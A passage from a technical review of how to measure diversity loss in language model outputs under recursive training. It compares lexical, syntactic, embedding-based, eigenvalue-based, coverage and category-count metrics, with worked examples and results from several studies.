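### Sentence structure and meaning

Two texts can use different words but the same sentence structure. To measure syntactic diversity, Guo and colleagues use a parser to turn each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which. They then convert each tree into a vector with the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a standard method for comparing graphs, so that similar structures have vectors that are close together. The score is the average distance between all pairs of vectors. "Lying to a friend is never acceptable" and "Lying to a friend is always acceptable" have the same structure but opposite meanings. "You should never lie to a friend" means much the same as the first sentence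 but has a different structure. Syntactic diversity therefore measures style, and the score can stay the same when a moral position disappears from the output.

To measure diversity of meaning, evaluators use embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual score is the mean pairwise cosine distance, the average of 1 − cos(x, y) over all pairs of embeddings x and y. If two different survey answers always had a distance of 1, this score would equal the diversity index calculated earlier, which falls from 0.678 to 0.665 without the answer "never".

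*LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used embedding distances to follow three chat models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, that repeatedly read each other's answers without being retrained. The pool of posts they read began with 7 positive, 7 neutral and 6 negative posts. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the pool and then gave a one-sentence view of Bitcoin's future, and one answer from each model joined the pool. A combined measure of the distances between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5, which showed that the models had converged but not what they had converged on. The text showed that, by the end, all three were writing nearly the same sentence, which predicted mainstream adoption and mentioned volatility and security concerns.

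### Scores based on eigenvalues

An average distance reduces the distances between all pairs of outputs to one number. Some newer scores instead use the eigenvalues of the whole similarity matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each of several independent directions.

The Vendi score starts with a matrix K that holds the similarity between every pair of outputs, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing K by the number of outputs gives eigenvalues λ that add up to 1, so they can be treated like shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

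Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

If different survey answers have no similarity, the eigenvalues are the five shares and the Vendi score, the effective number of different answers, is 3.62. Without "never", the score falls by 7 per cent to 3.36. A variant that squares the eigenvalues, 1/Σλ², falls by only 4 per cent, from 3.11 to 2.99, for the same reason that the diversity index responds slowly. Hill numbers allow the same choice of weighting for counts of named categories.

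Answers that differ by one word are unlikely to count as completely unrelated. If we assume a similarity of 0.9 between any two of them, the Vendi score is 1.38 with "never" and 1.36 without it.

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-determinant, which treats small eigenvalues very differently. The paper makes the embeddings the columns of a matrix M and calculates the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ, which is m × m if each embedding has m numbers. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of G's eigenvalues. It falls towards minus infinity if the outputs stop varying in even one direction.

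Suppose the embedding has five dimensions and gives each survey answer its own axis. The eigenvalues are then the counts 2, 8, 30, 45 and 15, and the log-determinant is 12.7. Halving any one count lowers this score by ln 2, or 0.69, whether there were 2 copies or 45, which helps detect losses of rare answers. But the score also depends on the number of texts. A sample of 200 answers with the same shares would double every count and raise the score by 5 × 0.69. The SIGMA correction subtracts m ln n, where n is the number of texts, which gives −10.3 for either sample. It also adds a small constant to every eigenvalue, so that the score stays finite after an answer disappears.

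| Score for the survey answers | With "never" | Without "never" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.037 | 0.030 | −18% |
| 1 − self-BLEU | 0 | 0 | none |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.678 | 0.665 | −2% |
| Vendi score | 3.62 | 3.36 | −7% |
| Vendi score, with similarity 0.9 between different answers | 1.38 | 1.36 | −1% |
| Corrected log-determinant, without the added constant | −10.3 | minus infinity | total |

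In real embeddings, opinions share axes, and every text has some component in most directions. Losing one opinion would therefore usually shrink several eigenvalues slightly without reducing any to zero.

Gu and colleagues tested the score on chains of 50 generations trained on technical prose. They gave every generation the same prompts and used the same 384-dimensional encoder throughout. When each generation restarted from the same base model, the corrected log-determinant fell by 151 over the chain. Spread over 384 directions, that drop left the typical direction with about 67 per cent of its original strength. When each generation inherited the previous one's weights, the score fell by 1,537, and the typical direction kept only about 2 per cent. Restarting from a base model therefore seems to preserve a lot of variety, though the experiment does not show what the lost variety consisted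 of.

They also calculated a cautious upper bound for cases in which the evaluator embeds only some of the outputs. It allows for the unseen texts adding as much as they can to every direction. The bound fell by 142 in the restarted chain but by only 2 in the chain with inherited weights. Gu and colleagues interpret a sharp fall in one score while the other stays level as a sign of early collapse. "Early" seems inaccurate after 50 generations and a contraction of 98 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the cautious bound would have missed the loss.

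### Six generations of news, abstracts and stories

Guo and colleagues tracked several kinds of diversity across model generations in an early experiment. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories from short prompts. Generation 1 trained on human examples. Each later generation started from a fresh copy of the base model and trained only on the previous generation's output (the replacement regime). The table gives the diversity scores as percentages.

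| Task and score | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: distinct-2 | 48.1 | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| News: syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News: semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts: distinct-2 | 35.4 | 20.7 | 13.3 |
| Abstracts: syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts: semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories: distinct-2 | 30.5 | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| Stories: syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
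| Stories: semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Guo and colleagues found that lexical diversity fell steadily in all three tasks. Syntactic diversity fell by about half between generations 1 and 6 in news and stories, but in abstracts it rose above the human level for two generations before falling back. Semantic diversity, measured by the mean distance between sentence embeddings, hardly changed. They conclude that synthetic training data affect the form of the output more than its content.

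They also report that diversity fell fastest in story generation, the task that leaves the model most freedom. Between generations 1 and 6, syntactic diversity did fall fastest in stories, by 54 per cent compared with 50 per cent in news, but distinct-2 fell by only 17 per cent in stories, compared with 32 per cent in news and 36 per cent in abstracts. The stories had already lost more than half of their lexical diversity by generation 1, before any model had trained on synthetic text. Ordinary fine-tuning and decoding caused that first drop, and recursive training added to it.

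The tasks are harder to compare because Guo and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.1 for news, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.9 for stories. At 0.1, the sampler nearly always picks the most likely token, which may explain much of the decline in news. The large gap between human and generated stories is more striking because it appeared under the loosest setting.

Two further tests on stories used more realistic conditions. In one, a filter discarded the 20 per cent of synthetic texts that scored lowest for grammatical acceptability, and diversity fell considerably faster. Quality filters tend to favour conventional text, so cleaning synthetic data may speed up the loss. The other test added about one fresh human story for every four synthetic ones in each generation, which slowed the decline only slightly. Fresh human data can bring back a lost answer, as in the survey example, but this result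 suggests it does not necessarily keep the output as varied as before.

### Does the training data change the outcome?

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied which properties of human data make a chain of models lose more or less diversity. They ran chains of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, a fresh model with one to two billion parameters trained on a sample from a pool of posts. The model's synthetic posts and new human posts then joined the pool. On one set of tweets, semantic diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of the added posts were synthetic. It fell further as that share rose to about half, and larger shares made little additional difference.

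They then divided four data sets into 800 clusters of related texts, ran two chains on each cluster and used regression to see which properties predicted the losses. Varied wording, measured by self-BLEU, was the most consistent predictor, and clusters with more of it tended to lose more quality and more semantic diversity. Higher quality and greater semantic diversity both went with smaller losses, although in the regression that pooled all the data, semantic diversity predicted only the loss of quality.

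High lexical diversity in the human data therefore does not guarantee resilience. This may be because varied wording leaves fewer examples of each pattern, so resampling loses more patterns, as in the theory of Seddik and colleagues. A regression cannot confirm that explanation, because varied wording may occur alongside the actual cause, such as noisy text.

Diversity losses in each kind of text also depended mainly on that text's own properties. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on all three kinds together, 18 of the 21 significant effects were within a single kind. Tweets could therefore become less diverse while Wikipedia-style text changed little, and a score averaged over both would understate the loss in tweets. An evaluator interested in moral judgements should measure diversity on moral questions, preferably on each one separately.

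### Are models narrower than their own training data?

A single round of training can reduce diversity. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, studied OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of language models whose training data are public. They took prefixes of three to five tokens from the training data, had the models continue them by two to four tokens, and compared these continuations with the originals.

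Different prefixes lead to different continuations, and we can learn little about the model from that variety. Wu and Farnia therefore subtract the entropy of the prefixes from the joint entropy of the prefixes and continuations. The exponential of the result is a conditional Vendi score, which they interpret as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. They tested greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token; nucleus (top-p) sampling with p = 0.9; and ancestral sampling, which draws from the full distribution.

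| Source of the continuations | OLMo: Vendi | OLMo: distinct-2 | Pythia: Vendi | Pythia: distinct-2 | GPT-Neo: Vendi | GPT-Neo: distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 0.71 | 263 | 0.70 | 260 | 0.70 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297 | 0.56 | 242 | 0.56 | 239 | 0.57 |
| Nucleus sampling | 287 | 0.52 | 232 | 0.53 | 230 | 0.53 |
| Greedy decoding | 219 | 0.28 | 176 | 0.27 | 179 | 0.28 |

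The output of all three models was less diverse than their training data under every decoding method. Greedy decoding lowered the conditional Vendi score by about a third. The gap was only 8 to 12 per cent with ancestral sampling, but that method doesn't cut off unlikely tokens, so some of the narrowing must come from the models themselves. Wu and Farnia found the same ordering when they counted the distinct semantic categories in the continuations.

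The gap depends heavily on the prompt. In a further test on GPT-Neo, it averaged 17 per cent across the three decoding methods with 8-token prefixes and 64-token continuations, but was 2.5 per cent with 32-token prefixes and 16-token continuations. A long prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations, so an evaluator who uses detailed prompts may find almost no narrowing in a model whose output narrows considerably with little prompting.

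### When a score misleads

Random noise raises diversity scores. Suppose "never" has vanished from the survey and one person's "usually" comes out as "usualy". The misspelling adds two new word pairs, and distinct-2 returns to 3.7 per cent. Something similar happens at scale with the standard next-token transformer tested by Jiang and colleagues. For the same total number of words, it used 47,381 different words, against 42,590 in a human sample of the same number of texts, yet it covered only 54 per cent of the human sample's vocabulary. Their figures imply that some 8,900 of the model's word forms, or 18 per cent, occur nowhere in 82 million words of human text from the same source. Some would be legitimate, since any new human sample also contains new words, but many are probably misspellings and invented names.

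Incoherence has the same effect on semantic diversity scores. Guo and colleagues found that the sentences in their generated texts fitted together less and less well while semantic diversity held up. Jiang and colleagues stitched together unrelated passages, which raised the average word entropy within each text from 5.44 to 5.60 nats, while repeating passages lowered it. A mixture of repetitive and stitched texts scored 5.44, the same as intact human text, because the two effects cancelled out. Raising the sampling temperature also easily increases scores, and Wu and Farnia conclude from their own comparison that matching the entropy of the training data is not enough.

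Length and sample size also affect the score. If the survey had 200 respondents with the same opinions, there would still be 11 different word pairs, but out of 600, so distinct-2 would halve. A new release that writes longer answers can look less diverse for this reason alone. Guo and colleagues sensibly cut all texts to a fixed length before counting, but this removes the ends of long answers, where a writer may put an exception or qualification.

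The Vendi score, by contrast, rises with sample size, because a larger sample contains more unusual output. In one of Wu and Farnia's tests on OLMo, the conditional Vendi score rose from 228 to 366 when the sample grew from 10,000 to 20,000. The variant that squares the eigenvalues rose only from 223 to 241. It is steadier because it gives less weight to rare output, which also makes it less useful for detecting the loss of a rare judgement. Fixing the sample size makes scores comparable, but a small sample can still miss rare content. Kovač and colleagues measured diversity on 250 texts at a time, and a judgement with a 0.2 per cent share would be missing from such a sample about 60 per cent of the time, even if the model had fully preserved it.

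Embeddings create a more serious difficulty for moral and political content, because sentences that take opposite sides can be almost identical apart from one word. Take these three:

- Lying to a friend is never acceptable.
- Lying to a friend is always acceptable.
- People may deceive those close to them whenever they like.

Suppose the cosine distance is 0.1 between the first and second sentences, which share nearly all their words, and 0.5 between the second and third, which express the same view differently. A model that writes the first and second equally often has a mean distance of 0.05. A model that writes the second and third equally often scores 0.25, five times as high, although both sentences express the same view. These distances are invented, and real ones depend on the embedding model. An evaluator can embed matched pairs of opposite statements to check whether the model separates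 them. SIGMA's score would not distinguish opposite stances even if their embeddings pointed in exactly opposite directions, because a vector and its negative contribute the same amount to the Gram matrix.

A score can also stay level while one kind of content replaces another. If "never" disappears from the survey and 2 per cent of answers become "It is purple acceptable", distinct-2 does not change. The Vendi score does not change either, as long as the new answer is as unlike the others as "never" was. Both scores would also stay the same if "never" and "always" exchanged shares, even though the survey would then show very different public opinion. Reference-free metrics depend only on how the outputs relate to one another, so they cannot distinguish a human range of opinion from an equally wide range of something else.

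In Kovač and colleagues' experiments on tweets by US senators, the models' output lost only a little semantic diversity over the generations. In separate runs, they varied the mix of left-wing and right-wing tweets in the human data and had a language model rate the political lean of the output. Extreme tweets on both sides became less common over the generations and neutral ones more common, while the proportion of moderate partisan tweets stayed roughly constant. The tweets were still mostly about politics, which may explain why the embedding-based diversity score changed so little. The evidence is indirect, since the runs used different mixtures and a model rated the tweets, but it fits the concern that extreme political content can become rarer without much effect on measured diversity.

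### What the scores are good for

A falling diversity score is much more informative than a steady one. When the prompts, decoding method, text length, sample size and embedding model stay the same, a sustained fall is good evidence that the output has narrowed. Gu and colleagues kept their evaluation constant in this way so that any change had to come from the model. Repeated samples of generation 0 show how much the score varies by chance, which can be used to set the threshold for an alarm.

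The scores are most reliable for severe collapse. When Jiang and colleagues copied one varied passage 512 times, the average entropy within each text rose from 5.44 to 5.74 nats. A score that compares the outputs with one another would have detected the repetition, because identical texts have a mean pairwise distance of 0 and a Vendi score of 1. Such scores can also detect several models converging on the same answer, even without a human sample for comparison.

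For rare judgements, diversity scores work best as a quick way to decide where to look. An evaluator can calculate them separately for hundreds of moral questions at each generation and inspect the questions where the answers have become more similar. It helps to use both a lexical and a semantic score, because in Guo and colleagues' news summaries the lexical score distinct-2 nearly halved while semantic diversity ended exactly at the human level. Questions with steady scores still need some random checks against human answers, because an opinion with a 2 per cent share can disappear without changing the scores enough to flag the question.

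## How much of the human range do a model's outputs reach?

Comparing a model's output with human text can separate two faults that a diversity score mixes together: output that no person would write, and human writing that the model never produces. Precision measures the first fault as the share of the output that falls within the human range, and recall measures the second as the share of the human range that the output reaches.

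If "range" means every answer with a probability above zero, a model that has dropped "never" from the survey about lying has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 98 per cent. But a model that still answers "never" once in a billion times has a recall of 100 per cent. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, use a graded version that avoids this problem. For a threshold λ,

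recall(λ) = Σ min(p, q/λ),

where p is an answer's share among people and q is its share in the model's output. With λ = 0.1, an answer counts in full as long as the model has kept at least a tenth of its share, so λ works as a threshold on tail retention. If "never" falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it contributes 1 percentage point instead of 2, and recall is 99 per cent.

Nobody knows p and q for free text, where hardly any two answers match word for word. Evaluators therefore estimate both ranges from samples.

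### Neighbourhoods around each text

The usual method comes from image generation, where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Collect N human texts and M model outputs, and convert them all to embeddings.
2. For each text, measure the distance r to its k-th nearest neighbour within its own sample.
3. Draw a ball of radius r around each text. The balls around the human texts approximate the human range, and the balls around the outputs approximate the model's range.
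4. Count the texts that fall inside the other sample's balls.

With x for a human text and y for an output, the count for recall is

recall = (1/N) × number of x with distance(x, y) ≤ r(y) for at least one y.

Precision is the same calculation with the two samples swapped. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) points out that recall is unreliable because it uses balls around the model's outputs. Models often produce a few bizarre outputs that are far from even their nearest neighbours. The ball around such an output is very large, so it may contain human texts that resemble nothing the model wrote.

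Their alternative, coverage, draws the balls around the human texts instead. They also replace precision with density, which counts how many human balls each output falls into:

coverage = (1/N) × number of x with distance(x, y) ≤ r(x) for at least one y,

density = (1/(kM)) × number of pairs (x, y) with distance(x, y) ≤ r(x).

Suppose an embedding gives each answer about lying a position on a line. Five people's answers lie at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7, where the answer at 0 is "never", and a model's four outputs lie at 5.1, 5.3, 5.8 and 6.1. With k = 1, the balls around the model's outputs have radii of 0.2 or 0.3 and contain only the human answers at 5 and 6, so recall is 2/5. Now the model adds one garbled text, which lands at −6. The nearest other output is 11.1 away, so the new ball stretches from −17.1 to 5.1 and includes the human answers at 0 and 4. Recall doubles to 4/5, although the model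 has written nothing like "never".

| Metric | Four outputs | With the garbled text added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 80% |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Density | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Coverage doesn't change because the ball around "never" has a radius of 4 and contains neither 5.1 nor −6. Density can exceed 1, as it does here, because each of the four original outputs lies inside two of the balls around human points.

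Naeem and colleagues found the same weakness in real image generators. When they added the most atypical outputs to samples of generated images, recall rose by more than 11 per cent for faces and 15 per cent for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2 per cent. They also simulated a distribution with ten clusters and slowly moved probability from nine of them to the tenth. Recall barely changed until the tenth cluster held 90 per cent of the output, whereas coverage fell steadily. Recursive training makes many rare judgements rarer at once, so this result is a strong reason to prefer coverage.

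### Choosing k and the sample sizes

Even a perfect model doesn't reach full coverage, because its sample and the human sample differ by chance. Naeem and colleagues calculate that its expected coverage, for large samples of equal size, is 1 − 1/2^k. A human text is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in the two samples combined are all human, and each has an even chance of being human. With k = 5, their recommended setting, a perfect model's expected coverage is about 97 per cent.

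A larger k raises this ceiling but can hide the loss of a rare judgement. In a survey of 100 people, only two answer "never". If identical answers share one position and "rarely" is the nearest alternative, the fifth-nearest neighbour of a "never" answer is a "rarely". The ball around "never" then reaches "rarely", so a model that has dropped "never" still gets a coverage of 100 per cent. In a survey of 1,000 people, 20 answer "never", so the ball includes only "never" answers and coverage correctly falls to 98 per cent. The metric can detect the loss of a judgement only if the human sample contains more than k examples of it.

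The number of outputs matters too, because a single output can cover every human text near it. If the model's share of "never" falls from 2 to 1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly still contain it, and coverage won't change. Even at a share of 0.1 per cent, 63 per cent of such samples would contain it. Batches of 100 outputs are better for detecting the fall from 2 to 1 per cent, which reduces the chance that a batch contains "never" from 87 to 63 per cent. An evaluator can generate many batches and report how often each human text is covered.

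### First results for language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied the original precision and recall to language models. They gave Meta's Llama 2, Mistral 7B and other models the first ten words of web articles, collected 4,000 continuations from each model, and compared each set with 4,000 human texts, using k = 4. The post-trained chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than the versions trained only to predict text. Larger models had higher recall.

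The comparison between base and chat versions is fairly well controlled, because both versions of a model used the same sampling settings. In a second task, writing short Wikipedia-style biographies, the chat models' recall rose considerably when the prompt contained more examples. These models could evidently still produce part of the missing range with a different prompt.

Before this work, the best-known comparison with human text was MAUVE, a single score from 2021. It groups the embeddings of both samples into clusters, which gives a human distribution P and a model distribution Q over the same clusters. It then mixes them into R = πP + (1 − π)Q and calculates two numbers for every π between 0 and 1:

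exp(−KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−KL(P‖R)).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from using the second distribution to predict the first. The two numbers trace a curve as π varies, and MAUVE is the area under it, which equals 1 when the distributions are identical. If each survey answer forms its own cluster and the model drops "never", this formula gives 0.9998.

A single score also doesn't show what kind of error occurred. Le Bronnec and colleagues used news articles on world affairs and sport as the human reference and compared two other sets with it. One contained only world news, so it lacked half of the range, while the other added business and technology and so went outside it. The two sets had almost identical MAUVE scores. MAUVE also showed no clear difference between the base and chat models.

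### Comparing models with an equal number of people

Coverage of 60 per cent is hard to interpret on its own, because a second group of people wouldn't cover everything the first group wrote either. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, solve this by splitting human texts into two halves. They use one half as the reference and measure how much of it the other half covers, and how much an equally large sample of model output covers.

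They used three tasks:

- The Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of uses for a rope (4,000 responses).
- The Divergent Association Task, in which people list ten words with meanings as different as possible (1,000 lists).
- Harry Potter fan fiction (4,000 excerpts of 200 to 250 words).

Yang and colleagues tested five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. They repeated the random split 50 times and averaged the results. All five models are small and dated by late 2026 standards.

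Unlike Naeem and colleagues' coverage metric, Yang and colleagues' gives every human text the same radius, the median distance to the 15th-nearest neighbour, so an isolated text doesn't get a larger ball than a typical one. With a separate radius for each text, still set by its 15th-nearest neighbour, the formula gives 99.997 per cent coverage for a perfect model. When Yang and colleagues tried this version, the held-out people covered practically everything in two of the three tasks. A test this lenient can barely distinguish good coverage from excellent coverage.

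The table gives averages over the five models. "Within range" is the share of outputs that fall inside at least one human ball, a form of precision.

| Task | Coverage at 0.3 | Coverage at 1.0 | Coverage, people | Within range at 0.3 | Within range at 1.0 | Within range, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.889 | 0.971 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Unrelated words | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.894 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
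| Fan fiction | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.885 | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.899 |

On average, the models' responses fell within the human range more often than people's did, but covered far less of it. The most extreme case was the smaller Qwen model at a temperature of 0.3. When asked for uses for a rope, it gave responses that were within the human range 99.6 per cent of the time but covered only 9.5 per cent of the human responses. It would have scored almost perfectly on a check for strange output.

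The relative shortfall was largest at the edge of the human range. Yang and colleagues ranked the human texts by how isolated they were in embedding space and examined the outermost 30 per cent. These are the results for the best model in each task:

| Task | Model, all texts | People, all texts | Model, outer texts | People, outer texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.622 | 0.889 | 0.274 | 0.674 |
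| Unrelated words | 0.666 | 0.894 | 0.153 | 0.647 |
| Fan fiction | 0.553 | 0.885 | 0.256 | 0.620 |

People also covered less of the outer texts, but the models fell further behind them there. For unrelated words, the best model covered 75 per cent as much as people did overall, but only 24 per cent as much among the outer texts.

Small samples can hide how far a model falls short of people at the edge of the human range. With 200 fan-fiction stories from the best model and 200 from people, the model reached 54 per cent as much as people overall and 61 per cent as much at the edge. With 2,000 of each, it reached 62 per cent as much overall but only 41 per cent as much at the edge. The additional human stories kept filling in the edge, while the model's additional stories mostly fell elsewhere.

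Combining the models did little to fill the gaps in their coverage either. With the same total number of outputs, a mixture of all ten combinations of model and temperature was barely better than the best single combination on the unrelated-words task and worse on the other two tasks. Even with ten times as many outputs as people produced, the pooled models covered only 79 to 89 per cent as much as people did.

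Reference-free diversity, measured as the mean distance between outputs, did not track coverage consistently. Across the ten combinations, its rank correlation with relative coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.89, depending on the task and the embedding model. Ten data points are too few to establish the exact strength of that relationship. Unlike mean distance, coverage identifies the human texts the model missed. In fan fiction, 89 per cent of the covered excerpts named a Harry Potter character, compared with 60 per cent of the uncovered ones. Uncovered excerpts were about twice as likely to introduce characters from outside the series.

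### How far can these results be trusted?

The finding that people cover more than AI models is robust. Yang and colleagues tried three embedding models and a range of radii, and the AI models covered less on average than people did in every combination. The size of the gap is much less certain. For uses of a rope, the AI models covered 21 per cent as much as people did under the strictest radius and 76 per cent as much under the most generous.

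Yang and colleagues also checked whether covered texts really had a counterpart in the output. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring texts without knowing their origin. For uses of a rope, they judged 77 per cent of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23 per cent of the uncovered pairs. For fan fiction, they found that only 32 per cent of the covered pairs clearly shared a specific event, compared with 11 per cent of the uncovered pairs. Coverage therefore works reasonably well for short ideas but is only a loose measure for long passages. A moral argument with reasons and exceptions is probably more like a long passage, so the output may leave out an exception even when the argument counts as covered.

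Two features of the data could exaggerate the gap. The rope and fan-fiction data don't identify the writers, so one person's work may appear in both halves, which would make it easier for people to cover the reference. The human fan fiction also consists of excerpts written for an online community, while the models wrote complete stories on request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the models' own limits.

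The main limitation for rare judgements is that a text at the periphery doesn't necessarily express a rare opinion. Yang and colleagues state that their ranking doesn't measure social frequency. Like sorting texts by a model's probabilities, it can place a common view at the periphery because the wording is unusual. None of the tasks involves moral or political views, and embeddings often place opposite stances close together. The study shows that models undersample the periphery, so the loss of rare judgements is plausible, but the study doesn't measure that loss.

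### Does a higher temperature help?

Coverage rose in all three tasks when the temperature went from 0.3 to 1.0. A year earlier, Verine and colleagues reported that raising the temperature often fails to improve recall and can reduce it. The findings are compatible because they mostly concern different parts of the temperature range.

Suppose a model gives human-like answers to the survey 99 per cent of the time, in the usual proportions, and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over 10,000 nonsense words. Sampling at temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1.

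| Temperature | Share of "never" | Share of nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002% | close to 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 2.8% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 1.2% | 83% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 restores "never", an answer that the lower setting had almost eliminated. Its share continues to grow a little above 1.0, but at higher temperatures the thousands of nonsense words dominate. The shares of all but the rarest human answers start to fall well before that point. Longer texts are more likely to contain nonsense because errors accumulate. If each of 20 tokens carried the same risk, the chance of a text without nonsense would be 82 per cent at a temperature of 1.0 and 21 per cent at 1.2.

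Verine and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. It depends on only a tiny part of the vocabulary being acceptable at most points in a text. They estimated that 90 per cent of the probability fell on about 0.03 per cent of the vocabulary in programming problems and about 4 per cent in stories. In their experiments, temperatures below 1 always reduced recall. As the temperature rose above 1, recall in stories and programming improved little or not at all, then declined.

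Yang and colleagues tested no temperature above 1.0, so they couldn't have observed that decline. For fan fiction, they also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which removes most nonsense tokens. The definitions differ as well, since Verine and colleagues measured recall in programming as the gain in solved problems from 100 attempts instead of one. An evaluator who tests a model only at a low temperature may conclude that it has lost judgements it would still produce at 1.0.

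Verine and colleagues argue that temperature is useful only if models are trained for recall. One of their modified loss functions raised a one-billion-parameter model's recall on stories from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent, while precision stayed at about 81 per cent. The MAUVE score fell from 0.104 to 0.096, so an evaluator who relied on it would have preferred the model with the narrower range.

### Do any of these metrics work?

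Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current metric of this kind is flawed. They turned failures reported by earlier researchers into simple tests, added some of their own, and applied them to six pairs of metrics, including precision and recall, and density and coverage. The tests used artificial data, so the correct behaviour was known in advance. By my count of their results, none of the six diversity metrics met half of the 30 pass criteria; coverage met 13 and recall met 9.

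Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one problem at a time, and that a metric which fails on simple cases is unlikely to succeed on complex ones. The second is that some of the tests may be irrelevant or faulty. They reply that rescuing any metric would require discarding a great many tests. They agree with the third objection, that a metric can be useful without being perfect, but insist that users should know which failures could affect their own case.

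I find that last exchange the most helpful, because several of the failures hardly matter for rare judgements. All the metrics failed to distinguish continuous numbers from finely rounded ones, for example, which is a problem for tables of data and not for opinions. Four other results matter a great deal:

- **A difference in one dimension among many.** Every metric failed to detect it properly. If two texts differ by 3 units in the direction that represents stance and by 1 unit in each of 99 others, their distance is 10.4. If they agreed on stance, it would still be 9.9. A reversal of the moral judgement thus adds only about 4 per cent to the distance.
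- **Sample size.** No metric settled to a stable value once the samples exceeded 1,000 texts, and many still changed at around 10,000. A fall in coverage between generations means little if the sample size changed too.
- **Simultaneous thinning.** Recall failed this test and coverage passed it, which agrees with the results of Naeem and colleagues. Probabilistic recall, a variant that replaces the yes-or-no count with probabilities, was the only diversity metric to behave correctly in all three tests of missing clusters, although its values didn't stay close to 0 and 1 in the extreme cases.
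- **Absolute judgements.** Räisä and colleagues conclude that no metric can establish whether a model is good in itself. Comparing successive generations is a more modest use, and the equal-sized human sample of Yang and colleagues makes the values easier to interpret.

Before relying on a metric, an evaluator can run a similar test on the actual data. They can delete all the "never" answers from a second human sample and recalculate coverage to see whether the metric detects the loss with the chosen embedding, radius and sample size.

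### Keeping the comparison fixed

Coverage is comparable across generations only if the human texts and the embedding model stay the same. The human texts determine the position and size of the balls, so replacing those texts changes the result even if the model being measured hasn't changed. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that precision had a standard deviation of 0.024 when they redrew the human sample and 0.005 when they redrew the model's output. Recall varied less with the human sample (0.006) than with the output (0.011). Coverage probably shares precision's sensitivity to the human sample, because both depend on balls around human texts.

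Changing the embedding model has a larger effect. In Yang and colleagues' fan-fiction task, the same output had an average coverage of 0.467 with one embedding model and 0.557 with another. Switching from the first to the second between model generations could therefore look like a recovery of nine percentage points.

The way embeddings are prepared can also change unnoticed. Researchers commonly compress embeddings to the directions that contain 90 per cent of the variation. Le Bronnec and colleagues chose those directions from the human and model texts together, so each new model would change the space used to measure it. Yang and colleagues chose them from the human reference alone, which is better for a series of generations.

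With a fixed reference, an evaluator can also follow individual texts. If the 20 people who answered "never" explained their reasons, the evaluator can record which of those explanations each generation covers and how often. If a later generation covered none of them, overall coverage would fall by at most 2 percentage points, but coverage of that group would fall to zero. As with perplexity by stratum, the reference texts must date from before the loss and stay out of all training data.

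## How are rare categories counted, and how many samples does that take?

The most direct way to check whether a model still gives a rare answer is to list the answers people give, match many of the model's outputs to that list, and count the matches for each answer. The reliability of the result depends on the quality of the list, the accuracy of the matching and the number of outputs.

### Coverage and retention

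Category coverage is the share of a fixed list of human categories that appears in the model's output. In the survey about lying, it falls from 5/5 to 4/5 when "never" disappears. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), which concerns artificial tables of records, reports the share of real categories that the generator never produces and their total probability in the real data. When "never" is missing, these figures are 20 per cent and 2 per cent, respectively. The paper repairs such gaps by freezing the generator's early layers and fine-tuning the top ones on real records from the missing category, so the repair works only if someone has kept those records.

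Coverage does not fall until the last copy of a category is gone, whereas tail retention falls to 50 per cent when the share of "never" drops from 2 to 1 per cent. Retention is best reported separately for each category, because gains can offset losses in an average. If "rarely" gains the percentage point that "never" lost, its retention is 112.5 per cent, and the average over the five answers is still 92.5 per cent.

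*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* measures tail coverage for image classifiers, which is the proportion of poorly represented classes to which the model still gives a probability above a threshold. For language, it measures rare-token mass, the share of tokens whose types were among the rarest tenth in the training data. Because rare-token mass is summed over all rare tokens, an increase in one rare word can hide the loss of another.

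### Which categories?

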